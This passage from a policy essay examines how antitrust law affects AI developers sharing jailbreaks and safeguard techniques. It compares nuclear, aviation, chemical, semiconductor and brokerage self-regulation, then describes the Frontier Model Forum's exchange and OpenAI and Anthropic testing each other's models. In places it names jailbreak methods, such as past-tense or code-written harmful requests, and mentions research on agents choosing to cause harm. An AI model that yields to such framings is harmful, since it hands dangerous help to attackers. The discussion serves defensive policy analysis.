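A company could use the exemption only as an "affirmative defence", which means it would have to raise the exemption itself after someone sued it. It would then have to prove that it had more likely than not acted in good faith and exclusively to address a covered risk. The bill defines "exclusively" to allow insubstantial other purposes. A company that received information would also need reasonable controls on using it for anything other than addressing a covered risk.

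These conditions could cause problems for general robustness techniques. Suppose Alder gives Birch a classifier design to stop questions about biological weapons, and Birch finds that the same design makes its customer service agents more reliable. Birch would risk losing its protection if it used the design for that purpose. Birch could argue that the original exchange was still for safety, but it would have to do so in court. An anti-jailbreak method that improved the whole product might never qualify for protection.

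The table compares how courts would probably treat different activities now and under the bill.

| Activity | Current law | Under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a technique alone | No agreement, so little risk | No exemption needed |
| Exchanging techniques or flaw reports | Usually the rule of reason | Exempt if exclusively for a covered risk |
| Exchanging price or cost information | Risky, especially between close rivals | No exemption |
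| Agreeing to delay a model | Possibly illegal automatically | Exempt if for a covered risk and with advance notice |

The third row could affect even technical discussions. The cost of running a classifier is important to a developer deciding whether to adopt it, but it is also part of the cost of serving customers. Anthropic avoids the problem by publishing its classifiers' computing costs. In a private exchange, lawyers might insist on removing such figures.

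Before a coordinated delay, companies would have to send the Department of Justice a written notice describing the risk and the planned restriction, but they would not need its approval. The public could not obtain the notice under freedom of information law, so outsiders would have trouble telling whether a delay served safety. According to Schiff's summary, companies must give notice before any coordinated action, but the bill's text requires it only for delays and other limits, not for sharing information.

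Despite the exemption, the Attorney General could ask a court to stop cooperation that violated antitrust law. The court could do so if the companies failed to prove their good faith and purpose, or if the Attorney General showed that their actions would probably increase the covered risks overall. For example, it could stop an agreement to withhold a model that defenders needed more than attackers did. Private plaintiffs could still sue over anything outside the exemption.

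Senators got a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies into the annual defence bill earlier in 2026, according to Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026). The exemption was still a proposal in mid-November. Johnson's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026) describes another bipartisan bill, which would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government agency, work on countering foreign distillation. Companies could learn from such guidance which defences work, even if it left their antitrust risk unchanged.

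### Safety standards and the fear of collusion

Some antitrust specialists think developers can do a lot without a new exemption. The legal scholar Herbert Hovenkamp notes in *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity* (2026) that about 600 private organisations set standards in the United States. The Supreme Court first approved standard setting by competitors in 1925, in a case about maple flooring. It became very suspicious of private safety standards in the 1960s, but courts now judge genuine ones under the rule of reason. One court upheld standards for commercial refrigerators because they gave manufacturers reasonable requirements and gave states a basis for their own rules. To challenge them, a manufacturer had to show discrimination or clearly anticompetitive conduct.

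Competitors have sometimes used safety standards to keep out better products. Hovenkamp describes how makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring organised votes within the National Fire Protection Association to reject plastic pipes, regardless of their merits. Plastic pipes spread rapidly after the association reversed its decision. In another case, a company's competitors submitted false statements that led an engineering society to disapprove its valve.

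AI developers could do something similar with a robustness standard. Suppose companies that run models on their own servers wrote a rule that every model must have a safeguard classifier its users can't switch off. Open-weight models could not comply. The rule might prevent real harm, but it would also remove competitors that offer cheap or free models. To decide whether the rule was justified, judges would need evidence of how much protection the classifier provided.

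Hovenkamp is much more sceptical about bare agreements to slow innovation, because competitors that control the pace would choose what was most profitable rather than what was best for the public. The Just Security article describes the same legal danger but proposes that Congress permit some coordinated delays, while Hovenkamp prefers standards organisations, possibly with government participation.

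Neither proposal replaces the other for robustness. A standards organisation can specify how well a model should resist a set of attacks and give companies time to comply. But when a newly discovered jailbreak works on several models, writing a standard is too slow. Researchers then need permission to contact each other immediately, which is closer to the proposal in Just Security.

Much of the opposition to an antitrust exemption concerns coordinated delays. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and for permission to coordinate the slowdown with competitors. Godoy's *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (2026) reports that Ferguson, speaking personally and without naming Anthropic, said people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption. He was concerned that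 new rules would keep out competitors while the exemption let established companies cooperate. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse. The administration took a similar view, according to the Law360 headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

The administration has been more willing to support cooperation against distillation, and in April it promised to help companies coordinate against it. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted antitrust experts about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most of the experts rejected a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies, including quick answers to companies that asked about specific plans. One warned that industries had often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

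The Chamber's question was about delays, so the answers don't show what the same experts think of sharing robustness techniques, which restricts competition much less. But the bill puts sharing and delays in the same section, so lawmakers who fear a cartel could reject both, even though exchanging jailbreaks or classifier designs doesn't require permission to delay models.

### Decisions that an exemption could change

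Legal risk adds a cost to the earlier example, in which sharing a technique was worth $4.6 million a year to the developer. Suppose the lost lead and possible leaks cost $4 million, leaving a net gain of $0.6 million. If the developer's lawyers also estimate a 1% yearly chance of an antitrust case costing $80 million, the expected legal cost is $0.8 million, and sharing is no longer worthwhile. An exemption that cut the chance to 0.25% would reduce the expected legal cost to $0.2 million and make sharing worthwhile again.

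But in the version where the developer would win many customers from a rival's failure, it would lose $0.2 million by sharing, before any other costs. An antitrust exemption, even one that removed all legal risk, would not change its decision to hold back.

Lawyers may also be more cautious than this calculation implies, because a lawyer who approves an exchange might be blamed for a lawsuit but get little credit for preventing an attack. Clear rules would help. The Forum's agreement suggests that companies can overcome the problem when executives want the exchange enough to pay for the legal work. Small developers outside the Forum have less money for lawyers, so that option is less useful to them.

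If the bill became law, its limits would offer a better way than further interviews to test whether antitrust law makes developers hold back. The Forum could count exchanges about weapons-related jailbreaks, which the exemption covers, and exchanges about ordinary prompt injections, which it mostly doesn't. If antitrust law was the main obstacle, the first count should rise faster than the second, provided the attacks didn't change much. If neither rose, commercial advantage or lack of time would be the more likely explanation.

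## Case histories: how other industries got competitors to share

An antitrust exemption would let AI developers share more, but it wouldn't give them an incentive to. Companies in several other American industries have shared safety knowledge or research with competitors for decades, and researchers can partly measure the results.

### Nuclear power: inspections by other companies' staff

On March 28, 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Other utilities' share prices fell too, and that December the nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit that inspects their plants. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling considered INPO as a model for oil companies and described how it works.

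INPO sends about 20 people to inspect each site every two years. A third are its own inspectors, a third are on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other utilities just for that inspection. They spend two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and another week or two writing up and reviewing what they found. Visiting staff take ideas back to their own utilities. INPO also posts useful lessons on a private website, without naming the plant.

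INPO grades each site from 1 (best) to 5. About 40% of sites get a 1. A 5 triggers a shutdown, and INPO last gave one in the late 1980s. Once a year INPO's president meets privately with the utilities' chief executives and reads out all the grades. An executive whose plant got a 4 has to explain why on the spot. Other utilities may then lend staff, since an accident at the worst plant would hurt all of them.

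A bad grade also costs a utility money. The NRC, the federal nuclear regulator, requires each reactor site to carry at least $1.06 billion of insurance to cover stabilisation and cleanup after an accident. Utilities buy this cover from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer much like the one Trout proposes for AI developers. The insurer can see INPO's grades and charges less for plants with good ones. It would also quickly consider dropping a utility that left INPO, though none has ever left.

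From 1984, INPO inspectors reported serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, including employees asleep at work. INPO's concerns prompted the NRC to shut the plant. A panel that INPO convened then condemned the company's plan for restarting it, and several top executives lost their jobs. INPO could not have achieved this through private embarrassment alone, because only the NRC could close the plant.

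Members of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) must keep its reports confidential and must not use its information to gain a commercial advantage, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). They also avoid bringing its documents into lawsuits. INPO does not lobby for nuclear power, whereas the American Petroleum Institute both writes safety standards and lobbies for oil companies. An industry representative told the National Commission that the American Petroleum Institute's standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator".

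Nuclear plants improved a great deal after INPO began. In the early 1980s, a typical plant produced 63% of the electricity it could have produced at full power and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007, median output was above 91% and most plants had no such shutdowns. Radiation doses and industrial accidents among staff had fallen by a factor of seven.

These are INPO's own figures, and INPO was not the only cause. The NRC tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram estimated in 2012 that deregulation and mergers had raised reactors' operating performance by about 10%. Every operator joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare with members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, note that this problem is common in concentrated industries.

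INPO has missed serious dangers too. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure. INPO and the NRC had both inspected the plant while the damage was growing. INPO then analysed what had gone wrong, and every American nuclear plant carried out its recommendations.

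Outside inspectors are valuable because companies often miss their own problems. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the nuclear industry, looked at more than 200 problems that a sample of plants reported between late 1996 and early 1998. Workers, NRC inspectors and equipment failures had revealed the problems, but the plants' internal auditors had found none of them.

The utilities probably had little to lose by sharing at first, because most had local monopolies. INPO says members kept sharing safety information after parts of the industry became competitive, though they keep some information on costs and power sales to themselves.

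### Aviation: reporting mistakes without punishment

On December 1, 1974, TWA flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its way into Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how early they could descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

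In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited pilots to report safety mistakes, but many did not want to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. So since 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, has collected the reports through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA removes names and other identifying details, then makes many of the reports public. Someone who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days normally avoids a fine or suspension, unless the case involves a crime or an accident.

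The Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than 1.5 million reports. This total doesn't measure how often mistakes happen, because people choose what to report and are more eager to report when they fear a penalty. The reports are most useful for finding hazards that nobody had noticed.

Airlines also pool data from flight recorders through Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), a programme that began in 2007 and combines this data with employees' reports. The non-profit MITRE holds the data. An airline can compare how often its pilots approach a runway too fast with the average for all airlines, but it can't look up a particular competitor's rate.

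The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) uses such data to choose safety measures, which airlines adopt voluntarily. It grew out of the response to two crashes in 1996 that killed 340 people. *A Stellar CAST* (Matthews, 2007) describes how manufacturers and airlines formed a joint safety team while a White House commission set a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80% in ten years.

CAST and the FAA say that the risk of dying on an American commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* attributes this to CAST's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities", so even the FAA credits cooperation with only part of the fall.

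Flying had also been getting safer for decades. According to the National Commission, major accidents fell from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five by 1991, while the number of flights grew ten- to twentyfold. Accidents per flight therefore fell by roughly 9% to 11% a year. Another decade at that pace would have cut that rate by 60% to 70% without CAST. However, progress had slowed by the 1990s, which was one reason for setting the goal. Major accidents are also a different measure from the risk of death.

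The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) measures fatality risk in full planeloads, so an accident that kills half the people on board counts as half a planeload. Its *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) lists 65 accidents over 23 years, which add up to 13.9 planeloads, or about 0.6 a year. One crash with no survivors would add as much to the total as 20 average months, so the size of any fall in risk depends heavily on which years one compares.

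Flying's *Have FAA/Industry Safety Efforts Worked?* gives a smaller fall, of 74%, in the rate of fatal airline accidents. It also reports that a similar joint committee for general aviation, which is mostly private flying, brought no significant improvement, so forming a committee and analysing accidents together was not enough. Airlines are few, employ professional crews and can install new equipment across a whole fleet, while private pilots have to be persuaded one by one.

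Sharing data does not guarantee that anyone will act on it. The FAA's *Increase Aviation Safety* (2021) shows that from 2016 to 2020, fewer than one in every 100 million people aboard American airliners died each year, far below the agency's targets. Then in January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators found in existing records that helicopters and airliners had come close to each other near the airport 15,214 times in just over three years, but nobody had moved the helicopter route.

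### Chemicals: promises that nobody checked

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990 only 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of the chemical industry, down from 30% in 1980, and most people did not distinguish between companies. The main American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt.

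Members agreed to six codes covering more than 100 practices, and shared advice at workshops on how to follow them. The codes required companies to keep reducing waste but set no target for how much, and each company assessed its own progress. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members, but by 2000 it had never done so for breaking the codes.

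King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, suggest that a large company might give a weaker one some of its technology if a better reputation for the industry was worth more to it than keeping the technology to itself. An AI developer would gain by helping a rival under the same condition. King and Lenox also saw a danger that companies would join a self-regulation program for the reputation and then do nothing.

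To find out which happened, King and Lenox used the emissions that plants must report to the government. They gave each chemical c a weight w based on how toxic it was, and added up a plant's emissions e:

E = Σ w꜀e꜀.

The study counted a pound of arsenic 5,000 times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol. It compared each plant with others of similar size in the same branch of the industry, using data on 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996.

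Members were dirtier than non-members to begin with, and they improved more slowly. The difference in improvement lost statistical significance when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, so they were more confident that the programme had not helped than that it had done harm. Toxic emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox credits public pressure and more efficient production for this progress.

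Comparing members with non-members can still mislead, because companies chose whether to join. A company might have joined because it expected trouble reducing its pollution. King and Lenox also had to estimate the size of some plants from unreliable production figures. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that a plant whose output fell by 20% might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to address the first problem by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant being studied. For instance, if strict local rules in New Jersey gave a company a reason to join, its Louisiana plant also became a member, even though nothing had changed in Louisiana. They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution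 across all plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing roughly four years of progress. The method fails if cleaning up one plant teaches a company how to clean up its others cheaply.

The programme seems to have done better on accidents than on pollution. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. A different method puts the reduction at only 0.66 accidents, which would still save about $180 million a year. The programme may have done better on accidents because an explosion destroys the company's own plant and makes the news, while much of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people and attracts less attention.

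The association made outside certification compulsory from 2005. If lack of checking had been the only problem, members should have improved. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents. The certifiers checked whether a company had a proper system for managing its risks, and a company can have such a system and still pollute.

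### Semiconductors: research that members no longer had to duplicate

In 1987, as American chipmakers were losing ground to Japanese competitors, fourteen of the American companies formed a research consortium called SEMATECH. Its budget was about $200 million a year, and the government paid nearly half. Members worked together on manufacturing methods and equipment but continued to design and sell their own chips, and SEMATECH couldn't sell any.

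Each SEMATECH member paid 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. Members also sent about 220 of the consortium's 400 technical staff, who stayed for between six months and two and a half years. Several executives said that technology spread most easily through these people. At first, suppliers that developed equipment with SEMATECH's help could not sell it to non-members for a year, which gave companies a reason to join instead of waiting for the results.

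In *High-tech R&D subsidies*, Irwin and Klenow (1996) tested two explanations of what SEMATECH did. Members' total research spending should have risen if SEMATECH got them to pay for research they would otherwise have left to others, and fallen if it mainly saved them from doing the same work 14 times.

Members' total research spending, including dues, fell by about $300 million a year. They paid roughly $100 million in dues, so on these figures they must have cut their own research by $400 million, or about $29 million each. SEMATECH's budget was $200 million, so a member could save that much if it found only about 14% of SEMATECH's work useful. Even without the government's half of the budget, a member that found the same share useful might have saved about $14 million for an average of $7 million in dues.

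The $300 million figure is only a rough estimate. Flamm and Wang, in *SEMATECH Revisited* (2003), found errors in the published results. When they reran one calculation, the fall in members' research spending shrank from 1 percentage point of sales to almost nothing. A version that gave more weight to larger companies still showed a fall of 1.5 points. Adding more companies and later years made the estimates less precise.

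Flamm and Wang also question whether lower spending shows that sharing was the main motive. Two companies that split the cost of some early research might then find later projects worth doing, so sharing could increase their spending. And if one company's research was of little use to others, a joint commitment to fund it could reduce spending.

SEMATECH's members kept paying after government funding ended in 1996, and contributed more than before, which is better evidence that the consortium was useful. But three companies had left in 1992 and 1993, complaining that too much money was going to equipment makers, and small firms said they couldn't afford the dues or spare their best engineers.

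American chipmakers recovered after 1987, but SEMATECH may have contributed little. The dollar fell, a trade agreement limited Japanese competition, and the market shifted from memory chips towards microprocessors.

### Brokerage: a private regulator with legal powers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. In 1938, Congress allowed brokers to set up such bodies under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). FINRA took its present form in 2007 through a merger of two older regulators. Almost every firm that trades securities for the public has to belong to it.

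When a broker leaves a brokerage firm, the firm must file a form within 30 days explaining why. Other firms check these records before hiring, and the public can look up much of the information online. Without this rule, a firm might quietly let a dishonest broker move to a competitor. Brokers sometimes sue over what a firm writes about them. New York's highest court ruled in 2007 that they can't sue for defamation over these forms, but firms have less protection in some other states.

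FINRA can inspect firms, fine them, and suspend or expel them. In 2021, it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million. The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

Shared records have not kept dishonest brokers out of the industry. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru reported in 2019 that about 7% of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and that past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to offend again. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those found another in the industry within a year. Some firms evidently hired advisers despite knowing their records. Misconduct might be more common without FINRA, but nearly every firm has to join, so there is no good comparison group. The SEC, the states and customers' legal claims also discourage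 misconduct.

Some critics think FINRA is too close to the firms that pay for it. Bernard Madoff, who ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, had held senior positions at one of its predecessors. FINRA's own review in 2009 found that it had also missed repeated warnings about another huge fraud, run by Allen Stanford. Others object to a private body having so much power. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC reviewed the decision.

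The SEC tried a voluntary approach with the largest investment banks in 2004, letting them assess much of their own risk. According to the National Commission, banks such as Bear Stearns underestimated the risk of falling house prices, and the SEC's chairman then ended the programme in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed". The financial crisis also ruined companies under compulsory regulation, so a legal duty would not necessarily have saved the banks.

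### What the successes had in common

The table compares the five cases. The chemicals column describes Responsible Care before outside certification.

| | Nuclear | Aviation | Chemicals | Semiconductors | Brokerage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common threat | Another accident | Fear of flying | Public anger | Japanese competitors | Investors' distrust |
| Verification | Inspections by peers | Flight recorder data | Self-assessment | Members' staff saw the work | Examinations |
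| Sanctions | Peer pressure, costlier insurance | None from CAST | Expulsion, never used | Later access for non-members | Fines and expulsion |
| Protection for those who report | Private reports | Names removed, few penalties | Not a main feature | Not needed | Some protection from lawsuits |
| Regulator in the background | NRC | FAA | Did not enforce the codes | None, but government funding | SEC |
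| Limits on commercial use | Members agree to them | Rivals' data hidden | Not a main feature | Consortium could not sell chips | Few |

All of these industries, including chemicals, faced a common threat, so a threat was not enough to make members act. The chemical industry also had a government regulator, but the regulator did not check whether companies followed the codes.

In the more successful cases, a company usually had to contribute before it could benefit. A nuclear utility that ignored INPO risked losing its insurance. A pilot avoided a penalty only by filing a report, and a chipmaker had to pay membership dues to get new equipment early. But a chemical company could benefit from Responsible Care's reputation just by joining. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes one result as adverse selection, in which the companies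 with the most to hide have the most reason to join.

King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders". King adds in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that programmes need impartial checks and a way to revise their rules. CAST is a partial exception because airlines adopt its measures voluntarily, but crashes cost airlines money, and the FAA can make a measure compulsory if they don't adopt it.

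These cases cannot prove that any of the conditions caused success. Six conditions, each present or absent, allow 64 combinations, and there are only five cases. The conditions also tend to occur together, since an industry with a strong regulator usually has inspections and penalties too. Well-known programmes are more likely to be the ones that lasted. The evidence is weakest for the most powerful programmes, because hardly any company could stay out and serve as a comparison. Researchers could test Responsible Care and SEMATECH more carefully because many companies never joined.

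### How far the comparison with AI goes

One clear advantage for AI is that very few companies build the most capable models. The Frontier Model Forum has six members, compared with 26 nuclear utilities in 2010 and about 160 companies in Responsible Care in 1996. Six chief executives could easily meet and hear how each company's safeguards had performed.

But AI developers compete for the same customers, unlike most nuclear utilities when INPO began. Anthropic would have good reason to object if an inspection team included Google engineers who might see an unreleased model, so INPO's permanent inspectors could be a better precedent than its visiting ones. AI developers could also build attack tools and test sets together while keeping their models to themselves, much as SEMATECH's members cooperated on the equipment they all needed but competed on chips.

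INPO's methods would also be too slow. A developer can release several models in the two years between inspections, and it might change its safeguards before a five- or six-week inspection ends. CAST had decades of accidents to learn from, but many of the worst accidents that AI developers want to prevent have never happened. Continuous reporting of near misses, as in ASRS, seems more suitable.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) can publish its reports because publicizing a hazard such as a mountain doesn't make it more dangerous. AI developers would have to keep reports of unfixed jailbreaks away from attackers, who could use them. FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, has the most experience with people who deliberately try to get around the rules, but it failed to uncover the Madoff and Stanford frauds.

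AI developers also lack the protection from penalties that pilots have. Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 after Amazon's researchers reported a way past its safeguards. A pilot in a similar position would normally have avoided a penalty, and other airlines would have learned from the report. To copy the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), the government would have to promise not to punish developers for honest reports, but still step in when a danger was too serious to wait.

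The Fable 5 episode showed that a regulator could have real power over an American developer, but it would have much less over developers abroad. INPO could influence every American nuclear plant because nobody can legally run one without a licence and insurance. After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, nuclear operators around the world set up a similar association that arranges inspections across borders, although no single regulator or insurer backs it. Foreign AI developers might join something like it if they also feared a disaster. But nobody can recall the downloaded copies of an open-weight model, so inspectors couldn't return to them as they can to a reactor, which stays in one place.

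## Case reports: what AI developers have published and exchanged

The simplest way for an AI developer to share safety work is to publish it. Since 2025, developers have also exchanged jailbreaks and other sensitive information through the Frontier Model Forum, and OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models. A good deal is publicly known about the papers and the tests, but much less about what the private exchange has achieved.

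### Ten robustness papers in 31 months

For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams counted the safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They went through the companies' websites by hand and used a program to search a large online archive for papers with safety-related titles and a first author at one of the three companies. They found 80 papers and put each in the category that fitted it best.

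| Subject | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Making better use of human feedback | 31 | 39% |
| Understanding a model's internal workings | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | 9 | 11% |
| Tendencies to seek power | 3 | 4% |
| Honesty | 3 | 4% |
| Building systems that are safe by design | 2 | 3% |
| Removing dangerous abilities | 2 | 3% |
| Building misaligned models to study | 1 | 1% |
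| Safety among several AI systems | 0 | 0% |
| Controlling models that may be misaligned | 0 | 0% |

Ten robustness papers is about one per company every nine months. The true number is probably somewhat higher, because Delaney and colleagues counted each paper in only one category, even if it fit several. For example, they classified Constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against written principles, as work on human feedback, although it also makes chatbots less likely to give offensive answers.

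The count also leaves out unpublished research and anything a company released in a form other than a paper. This matters more for robustness than for most subjects. Delaney and colleagues note that research on models' internal workings is fairly unproblematic to publish, while some robustness research is safer unpublished because it could teach attackers how to beat a defence. If the companies did equal amounts of research on each subject but published 80% of their work on internal workings and 40% of their work on robustness, they would publish twice as much on internal workings, which is close to what the table shows. The table is therefore weak evidence about how much robustness work the companies did.

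Because companies may do research they don't publish, Delaney and colleagues also considered whether each kind of work would improve a company's reputation, make it easier to comply with regulations, or make its product more useful. They identified three subjects that companies had published little on and seemed unlikely to have much more reason to study in future: safety by design, safety among several AI systems, and misaligned models built for study. Robustness was not among them, which is mildly encouraging for the supply of robustness research, but a company that does the research for its own benefit may still keep the results to itself.

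All three companies have published substantial robustness work since the count ended. Anthropic described two generations of its classifiers, Google DeepMind described its probes, and OpenAI explained how it trained GPT-Red. Researchers from all three worked together on the study that broke 12 published defences. Google DeepMind's six-month wait for "strategic" papers therefore hasn't stopped robustness papers from appearing, though it may have delayed some or kept details out of others.

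### How the Forum's exchange works

The Frontier Model Forum began in July 2023 with a mandate to set up secure ways for companies and governments to share safety information. It started with material that was already public. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on people misusing its models, the Forum made sure the right researchers at other member companies knew about them, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

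Sharing private information took more preparation. The Forum spent about a year working with its members' technical experts and lawyers to decide what members could share and how to protect them legally. It announced the resulting agreement on March 28, 2025, and all six members now exchange information under it.

The agreement covers flaws, threats and "capabilities of concern". Flaws include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in a model's training data. Threats include possible attackers and the routes they use. A capability of concern might be a new model's ability to help with a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack or act without human direction.

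The agreement also restricts what a company can do with the information. Suppose Alder sends Birch a jailbreak that draws out instructions for a chemical weapon. Birch may try the jailbreak on its own models, add it to its tests, and generate artificial examples to train a model to resist it. Birch may also use it to improve monitoring, do safety research, write internal safety policies or prepare for an incident. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine such uses, all of which have to serve safety or security, so Birch could not use the jailbreak to make its product more attractive in other ways.

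All three categories describe dangers and none is specifically for defences, so a new classifier design doesn't obviously belong in any of them. Members seem to have shared some defensive work too, since the Forum says they exchanged "enhanced safety protocols". The Forum has also used the exchange to write guidance on how models should respond to biology and computer security requests that could have a good or bad purpose, and to build data sets for testing those responses.

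The agreement is also meant only for serious risks to national security and public safety. It would clearly cover a prompt injection that threatened a power grid, but probably not one that made an agent forward a single customer's email, even if it worked on every member's agents. The proposed antitrust exemption has much the same limit.

### What the first year produced

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported that its members had shared information in all three categories, including "jailbreak repositories". Its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* says this supported members' efforts to make their models safer. In May the Forum said the exchange had led to concrete improvements across member firms.

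Neither statement specifies how many jailbreaks members shared, how many companies contributed, or how long recipients took to fix anything. The Forum doesn't mention any outside check on the results either. It has good reason to keep individual jailbreaks secret, but totals would be of little use to an attacker. The nuclear industry's INPO keeps each plant's grade private but publishes industry-wide figures.

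Without numbers, the Forum's claim of concrete improvements could describe very different results. Suppose members shared 200 jailbreaks in a year and 80 of them worked on Birch's model. The claim would be true if Birch already knew about 70 of those 80 and fixed five of the other ten. It would also be true if Birch had known about none of them and fixed all 80. The first case is plausible, since the industry already had most of what the volunteer coalition on pandemic crime published.

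### Companies outside the club

The exchange is a club good, and non-members include SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. If a jailbreak works on Claude, ChatGPT and SpaceXAI's Grok, the Forum's members can warn each other, but SpaceXAI has to find the flaw itself or hear about it some other way.

This could leave users of Grok worse off than if nobody had shared anything, because once the members fix the jailbreak, people who relied on it have more reason to try Grok. But users of Grok could benefit if the fixes discourage attackers from looking for jailbreaks that work on several models. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

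Limiting membership does have advantages. Members may share more when they trust everyone who will see the information, and a smaller group makes leaks less likely. A new member would also have to act on what it received, and SpaceXAI excludes jailbreaks from its programme for reporting security flaws. Chinese developers would be harder to include, partly because of export controls.

In February the Forum said it intended to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. In May it was still working on that expansion. It also hopes to distribute safety tools more widely, including some that are too sensitive to publish.

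On May 5, 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Digital Policy Alert. Government evaluators can test models before release, and developers may supply versions with some or all safeguards removed. An evaluator that works with several companies could notice the same flaw in their models, even if the companies never talk to each other.

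A developer can also test a rival's released model without any agreement and publish the results. In summer 2026, Anthropic (2026) ran simulations on eight models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot, along with its own. It was looking for agents that choose to cause harm, which is a different problem from jailbreak resistance. But because Anthropic published the work, three developers outside the Forum could learn from it as easily as members could.

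### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own internal safety tests on each other's released models, and both published the results on August 27. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards around its models, so the tests mostly measured what the models themselves would refuse. They don't show how well the complete products, with their classifiers and monitoring, would have performed.

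OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with four of its own models. For the main jailbreak test, it took 60 forbidden questions and asked each in about 20 ways, for example in another language or with distracting instructions. An automated grader rated how harmful each answer was from 0 to 1. The main score was the average of

1 − harm

over the most harmful tenth of the answers, or about 120 out of 1,200. This is much stricter than an ordinary average. A model that gave 60 completely harmful answers and 1,140 harmless ones would score 0.95 on average, but only 0.5 on OpenAI's measure.

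The two Claude models scored slightly below OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Those OpenAI models reason through a problem before answering, as the Claude models did in most of the tests. OpenAI's researchers read the answers themselves and concluded that most of the gap came from mistakes by the grader, which had often marked a polite redirection as a failure, more often with Claude. If OpenAI had wanted only to embarrass its rival, it could have published the raw scores without this explanation.

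The answers showed that both Claude models were most vulnerable when someone put a harmful request in the past tense, as if it were a question about history. OpenAI's older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were vulnerable to this much more consistently, and even o4-mini gave detailed advice when asked how restaurant owners used to fake records for health inspectors. o3 was less vulnerable to past-tense requests, but it was vulnerable to some requests written in code. Anthropic could learn from these results where to look for flaws, but not how OpenAI had trained o3 to resist past-tense requests.

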